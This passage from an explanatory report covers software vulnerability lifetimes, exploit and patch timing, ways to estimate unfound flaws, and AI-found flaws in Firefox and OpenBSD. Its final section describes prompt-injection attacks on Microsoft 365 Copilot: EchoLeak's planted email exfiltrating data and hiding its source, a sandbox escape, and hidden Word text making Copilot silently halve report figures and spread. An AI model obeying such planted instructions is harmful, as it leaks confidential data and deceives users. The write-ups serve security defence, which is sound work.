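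Ozment and Schechter also compared four versions using only the flaws found within six years of each release. The median lifetimes of these flaws were 878, 1,288, 445 and 645 days, with no clear trend. The 445-day median is based on only five flaws.

Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, which brought the total to 263 flaws over 22 years, and added 1,630 flaws in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Known flaws per line of code fell with almost every OpenBSD release and followed a similar pattern in Firefox. In newly added code, however, the rate rose and fell without lasting improvement. They concluded that both programs had become more secure with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. This evidence suggests that the programs improved because developers removed old flaws, while continuing to add new ones.

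Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent improvement comes from censoring, because people had not had long to find flaws in the last few releases. The decline across the early releases is more convincing, because by 2020 people had been searching that code for up to two decades.

The median lifetime of a flaw was 308 days in Firefox and 477 in OpenBSD, yet Firefox had almost ten times as many known flaws per line, so a short lifetime doesn't show that software is secure. Firefox has many more users and pays outsiders who report flaws, so its flaws are probably found sooner because more people are looking. The 477 days can't be compared directly with the 2.6 years from the earlier study, because the newer figure includes flaws in new code as well as old and is measured from the newest line that the fix changed.

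### Exponential decay and the case for safer languages

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured the lifetimes of flaws in a group of large open-source projects. They could not date each flaw exactly, so they designed a method to give an accurate average over many flaws. The average lifetime was about four years, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

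The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. In this pattern, people are as likely to find a surviving flaw in its tenth year as they were in its first. If the mean lifetime is four years, the share of flaws still hidden after *t* years is:

e<sup>−*t*/4</sup>

Half of the flaws remain when *t* = 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8 years. After ten years, e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 8%, remain.

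Google used this kind of decay to decide how to make its Android operating system safer, as it explained in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). Most of Android's flaws had been memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. C and C++ allow these errors, while newer programming languages such as Rust prevent most of them. If old code has already lost most of its flaws, Google can get most of the benefit by using safer languages only for new code, without the enormous job of rewriting all of Android in Rust.

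Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. The formula gives similar ratios after five years, about 3.5 (e<sup>5/4</sup>) if the mean lifetime is four years and about 7.4 (e<sup>2</sup>) if it is two and a half years.

Suppose a company that has added C++ code at a steady rate for decades adopts this policy and writes all new code in a language that rules out memory errors. By the same formula, 37% of the hidden memory flaws would remain after four years and 22% after six, even if nobody rewrote any old code.

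Google reported that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and said in a 2025 update that the share had dropped below 20%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, so a rise in other kinds of flaw can't alone explain the smaller share. Google was doing other security work in those years, so the change of programming language may not account for all of the decline.

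The exponential curve fits OpenBSD less well. Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models did not fit their data, and the later figures from Shi and colleagues also depart from the curve. Their median lifetime was 477 days. An exponential distribution with that median would put 90% of lifetimes below about 1,585 days, but the actual figure was 2,655 days. One likely reason is that security flaws, like ordinary bugs, surface more and more slowly once people have found the easy ones.

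### A flaw that stayed hidden for 27 years

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, whose developers had checked their entire code base by hand in a large security audit. The flaw dates from about 1999, early in the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and was still in the code when Shi and colleagues' data ended in 2020. Neither study could include it because nobody had found it yet.

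AI tools found other very old flaws at about the same time. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) mentions a critical OpenSSL flaw dating from 1998, which the security company AISLE found along with 11 others. In October 2026 a researcher used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the PHP flaws had been in the code for more than ten years.

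A few 27-year-old flaws are compatible with the view that software improves with age. If flaw lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, the chance that a flaw survives for 27 is e<sup>−6.75</sup>, or about one in 850. If programmers introduced 10,000 flaws into widely used software in 1999, about 12 would remain in 2026. OpenBSD alone is harder to reconcile with this distribution, which predicts only 0.3 survivors among 263 flaws, the number Shi and colleagues collected. This is another sign that the flaws hardest to find last longer than an exponential distribution predicts.

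The old flaws are stronger evidence against the idea that old code is safe to ignore. Unfixed flaws don't disappear as code ages. The measured decay reflects how fast people found flaws with the methods they had, so a new method can make twenty-year-old code worth searching again. Google's case for writing new code in Rust still holds, because Rust prevents memory errors whatever tools attackers use. But leaving old C++ code in place is riskier if anyone can search it cheaply.

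The discoveries will also distort the statistics for 2026. When developers fix many very old flaws, the average lifetime of the flaws fixed that year goes up, even though the software has become safer.

### From publication to the first attack

Published estimates of how soon attackers use a flaw after it becomes public range from about a day to four months. Garrity gives the longest, based on VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws. Rapid7 (2026) measured how long flaws took to enter CISA's narrower catalogue. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a newer Rapid7 average for severe flaws. *Forget zero-days* (TechRadar, 2026) gives an estimate from the security firm Flashpoint. *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) covers the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks known exploits.

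| Account | Delay | Type of average | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, on VulnCheck's catalogue | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 | Median | All those added to the catalogue, old or new |
| TechRadar, on Flashpoint | 44 days in 2025 | Average | CISA's catalogue and Flashpoint's own data |
| Rapid7 | 5 days, down from 8.5 | Median | Those added to CISA's catalogue |
| Help Net Security, on Rapid7 | 3 days in the third quarter of 2026 | Average | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity |
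| Tom's Hardware, on the Zero Day Clock | Just over 1 day in 2026 | Mean | Those with publicly known exploitation |

A median of 80 days and an average of 72 hours can both be correct for the same attacks if the first covers every flaw and the second covers only new ones. Suppose attackers start using ten flaws this quarter, which were published 0, 1, 3, 8, 70, 90, 200, 400, 900 and 1,500 days earlier. The median delay is 80 days and the mean is 317. If only the first four flaws were published this quarter, a firm that counts only new flaws will report an average of 72 hours.

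VulnCheck's median of 80 days is long partly because its catalogue includes many old flaws. Only 47.7% of the 884 flaws it added in 2025 had identifiers from that year (VulnCheck, 2026). Customers can't count on having 80 days to install a patch, because half of the flaws were attacked sooner, and 23.4% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication.

That last share was higher in 2025, at 28.9%, so the median fell from 120 to 80 days without an increase in the earliest attacks. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days had also held steady, so most of the speedup was probably among flaws that attackers began exploiting weeks or months after publication.

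Rapid7's three-day average is hard to reconcile with its finding that 71% of exploitation began within a week. The 29% that took longer would alone add at least two days to the average, so the other 71% would have to average less than a day and a half. This is possible, but the "average" may be a median.

The Zero Day Clock has the same censoring problem as vulnerability lifetimes. If attackers first exploit a flaw from 2026 in 2028, it won't count toward the 2026 average until then. The average delay for any recent year will therefore be short at first. The flaws of 2021, with a mean delay of nearly a year, have had much longer to accumulate late attacks. The reported drop from a year to a day is probably partly real, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of it is. When Help Net Security cited the clock in April, it gave an average of under 20 hours and warned that the data might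 be less relevant than they seemed.

A full breakdown of the time from publication to first attack is more useful than any average. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36% of them, within two to seven days for 27%, and within eight to 30 days for 22%. The other 15% took longer than a month. If those took a year on average, they alone would add 55 days to the mean, although the median flaw was attacked within a week.

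Changing the denominator can make attackers seem much faster than they are. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that among exploited flaws with public exploit code, attackers exploited 91% within 48 hours. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, gives the same 91% as a share of *all* flaws with public exploit code. If 1,000 flaws have such code and attackers exploit 50 of them, 91% is about 46 flaws by Cerrudo's definition and 910 by Lagonsin's.

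Lagonsin's version is very unlikely. VulnCheck found exploit code for 10,480 flaws with 2025 identifiers, though some of it didn't work. If attackers had used 91% of these flaws within two days, more than 9,500 would have been exploited, but VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws gained only 884 that year.

The fastest cases show how little warning a customer may get. In the quickest case CrowdStrike observed, attacks began 35 minutes after somebody published exploit code. Clubic (2026) describes flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded the first attempt to exploit these flaws an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US vulnerability database.

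### From the fix to the installation

Customers usually take weeks or months to install a fix. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days in the annual data-breach study by the telecoms company Verizon, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The credit-rating firm Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The two studies probably measured different companies or counted the days differently, because it would be odd for companies to take twice as long over the most dangerous flaws.

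Censoring can affect these figures too. A study that counts only completed repairs leaves out every machine that nobody patched, so the typical delay looks shorter than it is.

Comparing the 43 days to patch with the five days to a first attack makes the situation look worse than it is for most companies. The first attack hits one victim somewhere in the world, and each customer installs the patch on its own date. A company that patches on day 43 has been at risk for more than a month, but attackers may never have tried its systems. The danger is greatest for systems that anyone can reach from the internet.

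Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw before a patch is available. The Costa Rica News reports that a cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October 2026, four days before the official patch came out.

Disclosure deadlines push vendors to produce fixes sooner, but they can also expose customers. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, will publish details 90 days after it reports a flaw to the vendor, whether or not there is a fix. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, says the deadline will shrink to 30 days in 2028. The payroll vendor took 61 days to fix the payslip flaw, so it would have met the 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, the details would have become public on 14 March, and every customer would have had to wait a month for a patch. The vendor might have worked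 faster under a shorter deadline.

### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches faster is also risky, because an update can break a working system. Companies had far more patches to install in 2026 after AI tools found so many flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

In mid-November, several large organisations had serious outages within about a week, and some officials and experts blamed rushed patching. The table draws on an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. The two articles give different dates for the Microsoft outage.

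| Organisation | Date | Stated cause | Reported link to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 or 12 November | A hidden defect in a network fix, with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | An ageing communications system became overloaded | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems | None |
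| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed patches for the PHP flaws |

Officials have directly linked only the NSA outage to security patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching that followed the PHP alert. Senator Mark Warner suggested the wider series of outages came from organisations hurrying to fix flaws. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former NSA director of cybersecurity and deputy national security adviser, suspected the same. They may be right about some of the other outages, but the stated causes don't establish that, and old equipment is enough to explain the grounded flights.

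Even so, more patches will mean more outages unless the patches also become more reliable. If a company installs 200 updates a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage, it can expect an outage about every five months. If it installs twice as many, it can expect one about every two and a half months. The company could test each update for an extra week before installing it, but that would leave every flaw the update fixes open for another week. In CrowdSec's data, attackers had begun using 63% of the exploited flaws within a week of publication.

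## Estimating the flaws that nobody has found yet

A company planning its patching would like to know how many flaws its software still contains. Nobody can count them directly, but researchers can make a rough estimate from the flaws already found. They can compare what two teams find, check how often testing still finds something new, or extend the trend in past reports.

### Two teams, one program

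Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. The method is called capture–recapture, and it also works on software. Suppose a payroll vendor gives two teams the same version of its program and keeps them apart. The first team finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 15 flaws are on both lists. The second team therefore found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, the total is:

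60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different flaws between them, so about 105 remain unseen.

This method works only if the teams search independently, every flaw is equally easy to find, and nobody changes the program in the meantime. Someone also has to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. The first condition fails badly if both teams use the same AI tool, because they tend to find the same flaws. The second row of the table assumes that both teams find 40 of the same flaws.

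| How the teams search | First team | Second team | Found by both | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 | 95 | 105 |
| With the same AI tool | 60 | 50 | 40 | 75 | 70 | 5 |

Both rows describe the same program. When the teams shared a tool, they found fewer distinct flaws, yet the estimate makes the program look almost free of flaws. A vendor that wanted a reassuring figure could hire two teams that work alike. If each team instead searches a different half of the program, their lists barely overlap and the estimate is far too high.

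The estimate can be far too low when some flaws are harder to find than others, even if the teams are independent. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, which each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 1,000 hard ones, which each team has a 1% chance of finding. Each team will find about 60 flaws, and about 25 will be on both lists. The estimated total is about 144, but the true total is 1,100, so the estimate leaves out most of the hard flaws.

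The estimate is also sensitive to chance. In the first row of the table, the overlap could plausibly have been 10 or 20 instead of 15, which would have made the estimated total 300 or 150.

### When tests stop showing anything new

Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, suits a different method. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out the mathematics, which Turing developed during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes. Böhme applied it to software in *STADS* (2018), which treats each distinct behaviour of a program as a species that a tester might discover. If *n* tests have shown *f*<sub>1</sub> behaviours exactly once, the chance that the next test shows something new is about:

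*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

Suppose that each of a million tests shows one behaviour, and that 50 behaviours appear exactly once. Then 50 of the tests showed something that none of the others did, so a further test of the same kind should have about a 50 in a million chance, or 1 in 20,000, of showing something new.

*STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/*n*. After a million tests, this bound allows a typical error of up to 1 in 1,000, which is twenty times the estimate in this example. In practice the method seems to perform much better than this bound guarantees, and nearly as well as any comparable method could.

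*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if the tests have not exposed any errors, the Good–Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one. This is because any error would be a new behaviour, and most new behaviours are harmless. After a million error-free tests, the rule of three gives a tighter limit here, 3 in a million. But Good–Turing estimation can also project how far the chance of a discovery would fall after another million tests, which helps a vendor decide whether to keep testing.

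The result is a probability, not a number of flaws. A 1 in 20,000 chance could come from one flaw that affects one input in 20,000, or from a thousand flaws that each affect one in 20 million. The probability applies only to further tests of the same kind, not to inputs that an attacker chooses. A fuzzer that watched only for crashes would never have reported the payslip flaw.

### Extending the curve of past reports

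The third method needs no special testing, only the dates of past reports. If people find flaws faster than programmers add them, reports should gradually become rarer, and the shape of the decline should show how many flaws are left. A common version, the Goel–Okumoto model, assumes that the expected rate of discovery at time *t* is:

*N* *b* e<sup>−*bt*</sup>

*N* is the number of flaws at the start and *b* is the rate at which people find each one. The model assumes that every hidden flaw is equally likely to be found next, that people search equally hard throughout, and that repairs never introduce new flaws.

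Suppose people report 60 flaws in a program's first year and 45 in its second. The count has fallen by a quarter, so by this model the first 60 were a quarter of the total, which means the program began with 240 flaws and 135 remain. If the second year had brought 55 reports, the same calculation would give 720 flaws at the start. If it had brought 60, the estimate would be infinite because the count would not have declined. One researcher changing jobs could account for the 15 reports that separate an estimate of 240 flaws from an infinite one.

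Real data have been about as unhelpful. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, fitted the model to flaws found in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. The fit failed for Windows, and the other three showed no statistically significant decline. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from dozens of programs, he did find a decline, which implied a total of 1,521 flaws. Taken literally, that left 130 flaws to find across most of the major operating systems of 2003. Rescorla warned that the pooled data exaggerated the decline, partly because newer programs could not yet have old flaws.

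OpenBSD at first gave a clearer trend. In 2005, Ozment fitted curves to the discovery of its flaws in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. When he and Schechter repeated the analysis with more data the following year, they found that the decline in discoveries started later and was slower than he had predicted.

A new search method can suddenly make any discovery curve useless. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security flaws a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026. FIRST's June forecast of CVE records, which did not estimate hidden flaws, also proved too low. Discovery curves can be useful for planning staff over a few quiet months, but there is little reason to trust their estimates of how many flaws remain.

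### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw stops an attacker only if the attacker has found it or would have found it. Suppose the second team in the capture–recapture example were criminals. If the teams searched independently, fixing the first team's 60 flaws would remove 15 of the criminals' 50, or 30%. If both teams used the same AI tool, it would remove 40 of the 50, or 80%. The greater overlap makes the estimate of unseen flaws unreliable, but it also makes the repairs more valuable, at least against attackers who use that tool.

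Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, and got quite different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined 207 flaws that a private group had known about over 14 years. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had found 0.87% of such flaws after 90 days and about 5.7% after one year. After 14 years the figure was 40%. If outsiders had found 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, they would have found 56% by then, so the flaws that survive the first few years may be harder to find than the rest.

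In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. They included only flaws rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity flaws.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
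| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the study covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15% to 20%, as Naked Security reported at the time. Herr and colleagues then discovered that many of the duplicates in Chrome's records were repeat reports from a single source, either Google's own testing system or one person. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them as the finder.

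Much of the gap between the studies comes from the kinds of flaw they covered. The RAND collection was meant to resemble what a government might keep for spying, so it probably contained flaws that were hard to find and useful in attacks. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had chosen to report in popular open-source products, which many people search, sometimes for a reward. More people find the easier flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two grades of severity.

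The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a second discovery only when somebody made the flaw public, which may be long after they found it. Herr and colleagues counted one only if the second report arrived before the fix, since nobody gets much credit for reporting a flaw after that. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, but fixes may have prevented many later ones.

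Neither study would count an attacker who found a flaw and told nobody, so both rates may underestimate what attackers know. But the rate from Herr and colleagues may be too high in another respect, because some second discoveries weren't independent. Researchers read each other's work and then look in the same places.

Many people now use the same few AI models to search the same code, which ought to raise the rate. The evidence from 2026 is still thin, and nobody appears to have published a figure comparable with those from 2017. The duplicates that Anthropic removed from its totals don't provide one, because they came from its own searches. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that some of the less serious bugs Claude found were of a kind that fuzzers traditionally catch, while others were types of logic error that fuzzers had never uncovered. This suggests that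 two people using the same model will often find the same flaws, and that someone using a different kind of tool may miss them.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

The security researcher Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, have asked whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. Suppose an attacker secretly knows of one flaw in a program, and the vendor finds and fixes 50 flaws at random. If the program has 100 flaws, the vendor has a 50% chance of fixing the attacker's. If it has 10,000, the chance is 0.5%, and the attacker can easily find another. Finding and fixing flaws therefore makes software much safer if flaws are sparse, but hardly any safer if they are dense.

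Rescorla suspected that the second case was closer to the truth. He could not rule out that people went on finding flaws in a given release at a constant rate, in which case the supply was "effectively infinite". Publishing a flaw would then do harm, because it tells every attacker about a weakness that few of them would have found, while many customers are slow to install the fix. By his reasoning, publishing reduces the total cost of attacks only if:

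*p* (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, *C*<sub>priv</sub> is the damage from attacks while only a few people know of the flaw, and *C*<sub>pub</sub> is the damage from attacks after publication. If *p* is 12.7%, the secret attacks would have to do almost seven times as much damage as the public ones. If *p* is 40%, the figure RAND found after 14 years, they would have to do one and a half times as much.

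The formula is useful because it shows what the decision depends on, but two of its inputs have changed since 2005. Rescorla pointed out that faster patching would lower *C*<sub>pub</sub> and make publication look better, and browsers now mostly update themselves. Cheap AI searches have probably raised *p*. The case for finding and fixing flaws in a modern browser is therefore much stronger than his figures suggest, though his worry still partly applies to software whose users take months to install a patch.

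His evidence for a constant rate was weaker than his argument. Each of the four releases had between 39 and 111 known flaws, too few to detect a slow decline reliably. The trend was downward in three of them, though not by enough to rule out chance. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching, and a growing number of searchers could have hidden a real decline.

When Rescorla circulated the paper in 2004, people on security mailing lists raised other objections. Whelan (2004), in *Paper announcement*, compared the situation to a leaking ship, where bailing may be all that keeps the ship afloat even if the water level stays the same. This is a good point about a product that keeps receiving new code, but a weaker reply to Rescorla, who had tried to avoid the problem by following single releases. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, different people tended to find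 the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and that nobody had studied it enough.

### The 271 flaws in Firefox 150

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* made the boldest claim that flaws are sparse enough to exhaust, concluding that Firefox contains a limited number of them and that it is becoming possible to find every one. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.

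The argument behind this has three steps:

1. Mozilla had found no type of flaw that human experts could discover and the model could not.
2. The model had found no flaw that an expert could not, in principle, have discovered too.
3. Programmers build Firefox from separate parts so that people can understand it, which limits how obscure its flaws can be.

If all this is right, attackers can find roughly the same flaws as the model, and Mozilla can work through them. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to find them all. Attackers lose much of that advantage when searching for flaws costs little.

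The first two steps rest on the flaws that people and the model had found by then, so they can't rule out a type of flaw that both had missed. Fuzzers had tested Firefox heavily for years but missed logic errors that AI models later found. A very small web page could trigger one flaw by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table in an unusual way. Two others were 15 and 20 years old. Anyone who judged Firefox by its fuzzing results in 2025 would have thought it had far fewer flaws than it did, and anyone who judges it by one AI model's results today could make the same mistake.

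Mozilla's engineers were more cautious a couple of weeks later. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* acknowledged that they had not reached the bottom of the browser's hidden flaws. Their searches still concentrated on parts of the code that people and automated signals had picked out. The 423 fixes that month also came from several sources:

| Source of the flaws fixed in April 2026 | Number |
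|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |

Mozilla gives the last three counts only as rough thirds of 111. Even so, outsiders and other methods still found flaws during the largest search in the browser's history, and Mozilla noticed a significant increase in outside reports over those months.

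More flaws have come to light since. On 14 July, Mozilla (2026) fixed two critical ones for which exploit code was already public, though it knew of no attacks. A week later, Mozilla (2026) credited individual researchers with finding several high-severity flaws in Firefox 153, including one that let an attacker escape the sandbox, which separates a website's code from the rest of the computer. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed another 167 in late October with help from OpenAI's tools. In November, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some or all of the 81 may be among the 167.

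These later discoveries show that the April search missed some flaws, unless programmers introduced all of them after that search, which seems unlikely. They don't show that the supply of flaws is endless. Plotting Firefox's CVE records can't settle the question either, because Mozilla has changed how it counts flaws. In Firefox 150, three records covered 316 flaws that Mozilla's own staff had found. Each internally found memory-safety flaw now gets its own advisory, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

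A better test would be capture–recapture, with OpenAI running its model on the version of Firefox that Claude searched. Mozilla had already fixed Claude's 271 flaws when OpenAI's model ran, so nobody knows how many of them it would also have found. Suppose all 81 of the flaws it did find were already in the older version. If it found those and 200 of Claude's 271, the estimated total would be 381, with 29 unseen. If it found those and only 50 of Claude's, the total would be 710, with 358 unseen. The first result would support Mozilla's claim, but two language models trained on much the same material may well miss the same flaws, so it would be wise to include a team that uses neither model.

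### A supply that programmers keep refilling

Even if the flaws in one version are finite, Firefox keeps changing. When programmers add flaws at a steady rate and people find them at a steady rate, the number hidden at any time settles at a simple product:

hidden flaws = flaws added per year × average lifetime in years

A program that gains 100 flaws a year, lasting four years on average, has about 400 hidden flaws. If better tools cut the average lifetime to six months, the number falls to 50. The number will not reach zero while anyone is still writing flawed code, and if programmers start adding 200 flaws a year, it rises to 100 hidden flaws.

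Whether flaws are sparse or dense therefore depends partly on how quickly a vendor searches new code. Mozilla said in May that it planned to have AI models check each change as it enters the code, which would shorten the lifetimes of flaws more than occasional sweeps of the whole browser. Since September it has also released new versions more often, so both fixes and any new mistakes that the checks miss reach users sooner.

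Vendors can also remove flaws without finding them individually. Researchers had reported several ways of escaping Firefox's sandbox by tampering with objects shared by different parts of the browser. Mozilla locked those objects instead of fixing each case, and its logs later recorded many failed attempts by the AI model to use this route. The change blocked both known and unknown flaws of this kind, so nobody needs to know how many were left.

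Mozilla's optimism depends on people still being able to understand the code. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that AI-assisted development could make programs too complicated for that, and that flaws could then become harder to find at least as fast as the ability to find them improves.

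## How flaws in workplace AI systems appear and return after deployment

AI assistants often don't fit the assumption behind estimates of hidden flaws, which is that a flaw stays in one version of a program until a programmer removes it. A model may follow an attacker's instruction even though no line of code is wrong, and the vendor may replace the model overnight. Several well-documented cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail, files, calendar and chats.

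### What counts as a flaw when no line of code is wrong

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by the harm an attacker can do and doesn't mention faulty code. A model that misreads a table and gets a total wrong has made an ordinary mistake, but if the total is wrong because a supplier hid an instruction in the table, the supplier has broken the integrity of the report and the system has a flaw.

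CVE-2026-32193 is the easiest case to classify. Copilot draws charts and processes spreadsheets by writing a short program and running it in a sandbox with no internet access. In Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), Ori Lahav describes how code in the sandbox could take over the machine hosting it. A background service on that machine accepted requests without checking who had sent them. Unlike the sandbox, the machine had internet access, so an attacker could use it to send prompts to the victim's Copilot and read the answers.

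Lahav counted five issues, all in ordinary software that Copilot shares with other products of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. He did much of the work in a sandbox that he rented directly from Azure, without using Copilot's language model. Microsoft fixed the first part of the chain 37 days after his report and the escape after about two months. Programmers could add the missing checks, and testers could repeat the same request to see whether it still worked. However, Lahav's attack began with hidden text in a Word document, and the repairs he lists did not address that.

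EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025, is harder to classify. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot a business question, Copilot's search may retrieve that email. The model then follows the instructions and puts confidential information into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

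The attack got past four protections, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Two had ordinary gaps. A filter that removed outside links missed some ways of writing them, and the browser's list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service that would forward requests to other sites. The other two depended on the model or on judging text. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email contained an instruction not to mention the email. A classifier was supposed to detect injected instructions, but these read as if they were meant for the email's human recipient, like the instructions in much normal office mail.

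Ravia's team describes the flaw as a "scope violation", in which text from outside the company directs the model to the company's internal data. This definition is helpful because it doesn't depend on whether the wording looks malicious. EchoLeak violated the security goal that an outsider's email must not control what happens to the company's data. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that the flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3.

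The third case is a model that follows hidden text only sometimes. Copilot usually ran Lahav's disguised code, but on rare occasions it inspected the code first and declined to run it. A classifier that merely misses an injected instruction seems imperfect rather than flawed, and the CVE Program similarly advises against treating most evasions of a spam filter as vulnerabilities. But if the assistant then leaks a confidential file, an attacker has broken a security goal, even if the attack rarely works. For example, if hidden text succeeds once in 50 attempts and an attacker sends it to 500 employees, about ten will be victims.

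Inconsistent behaviour also makes repairs hard to check. If an attack works once in 50 attempts on average, and the vendor retries it 20 times after a change that made no difference, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. If they all fail, the vendor will probably conclude that the change worked.

| Case | Cause | How to check a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot sandbox escape | Missing checks in ordinary software | Send the same request again |
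| EchoLeak | The model obeyed an outsider's email, and two filters had gaps | Retest the filters directly, and the model with many wordings |
| Hidden text that works only sometimes | The model's response varies | Repeat the attack many times, with many wordings |

### Copilot for Word, March to July 2026

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot falsify a report. He wrote them in small white type on a white background. Word removes colour and type size before it passes text to the model, so the model received the instructions as ordinary text. In his demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in the report it was drafting and copied the hidden instructions into the finished file, without notifying the user of either change.

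The new report could then infect others. The Hacker News describes a second session in which Måløy gave Copilot only the infected first-quarter report. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the instructions again. The original document was no longer involved, so an investigator would have found only a file that a colleague had written. The attack spreads only when someone uses an infected file in another Copilot draft or edit.

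The dates below come from The Hacker News and iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
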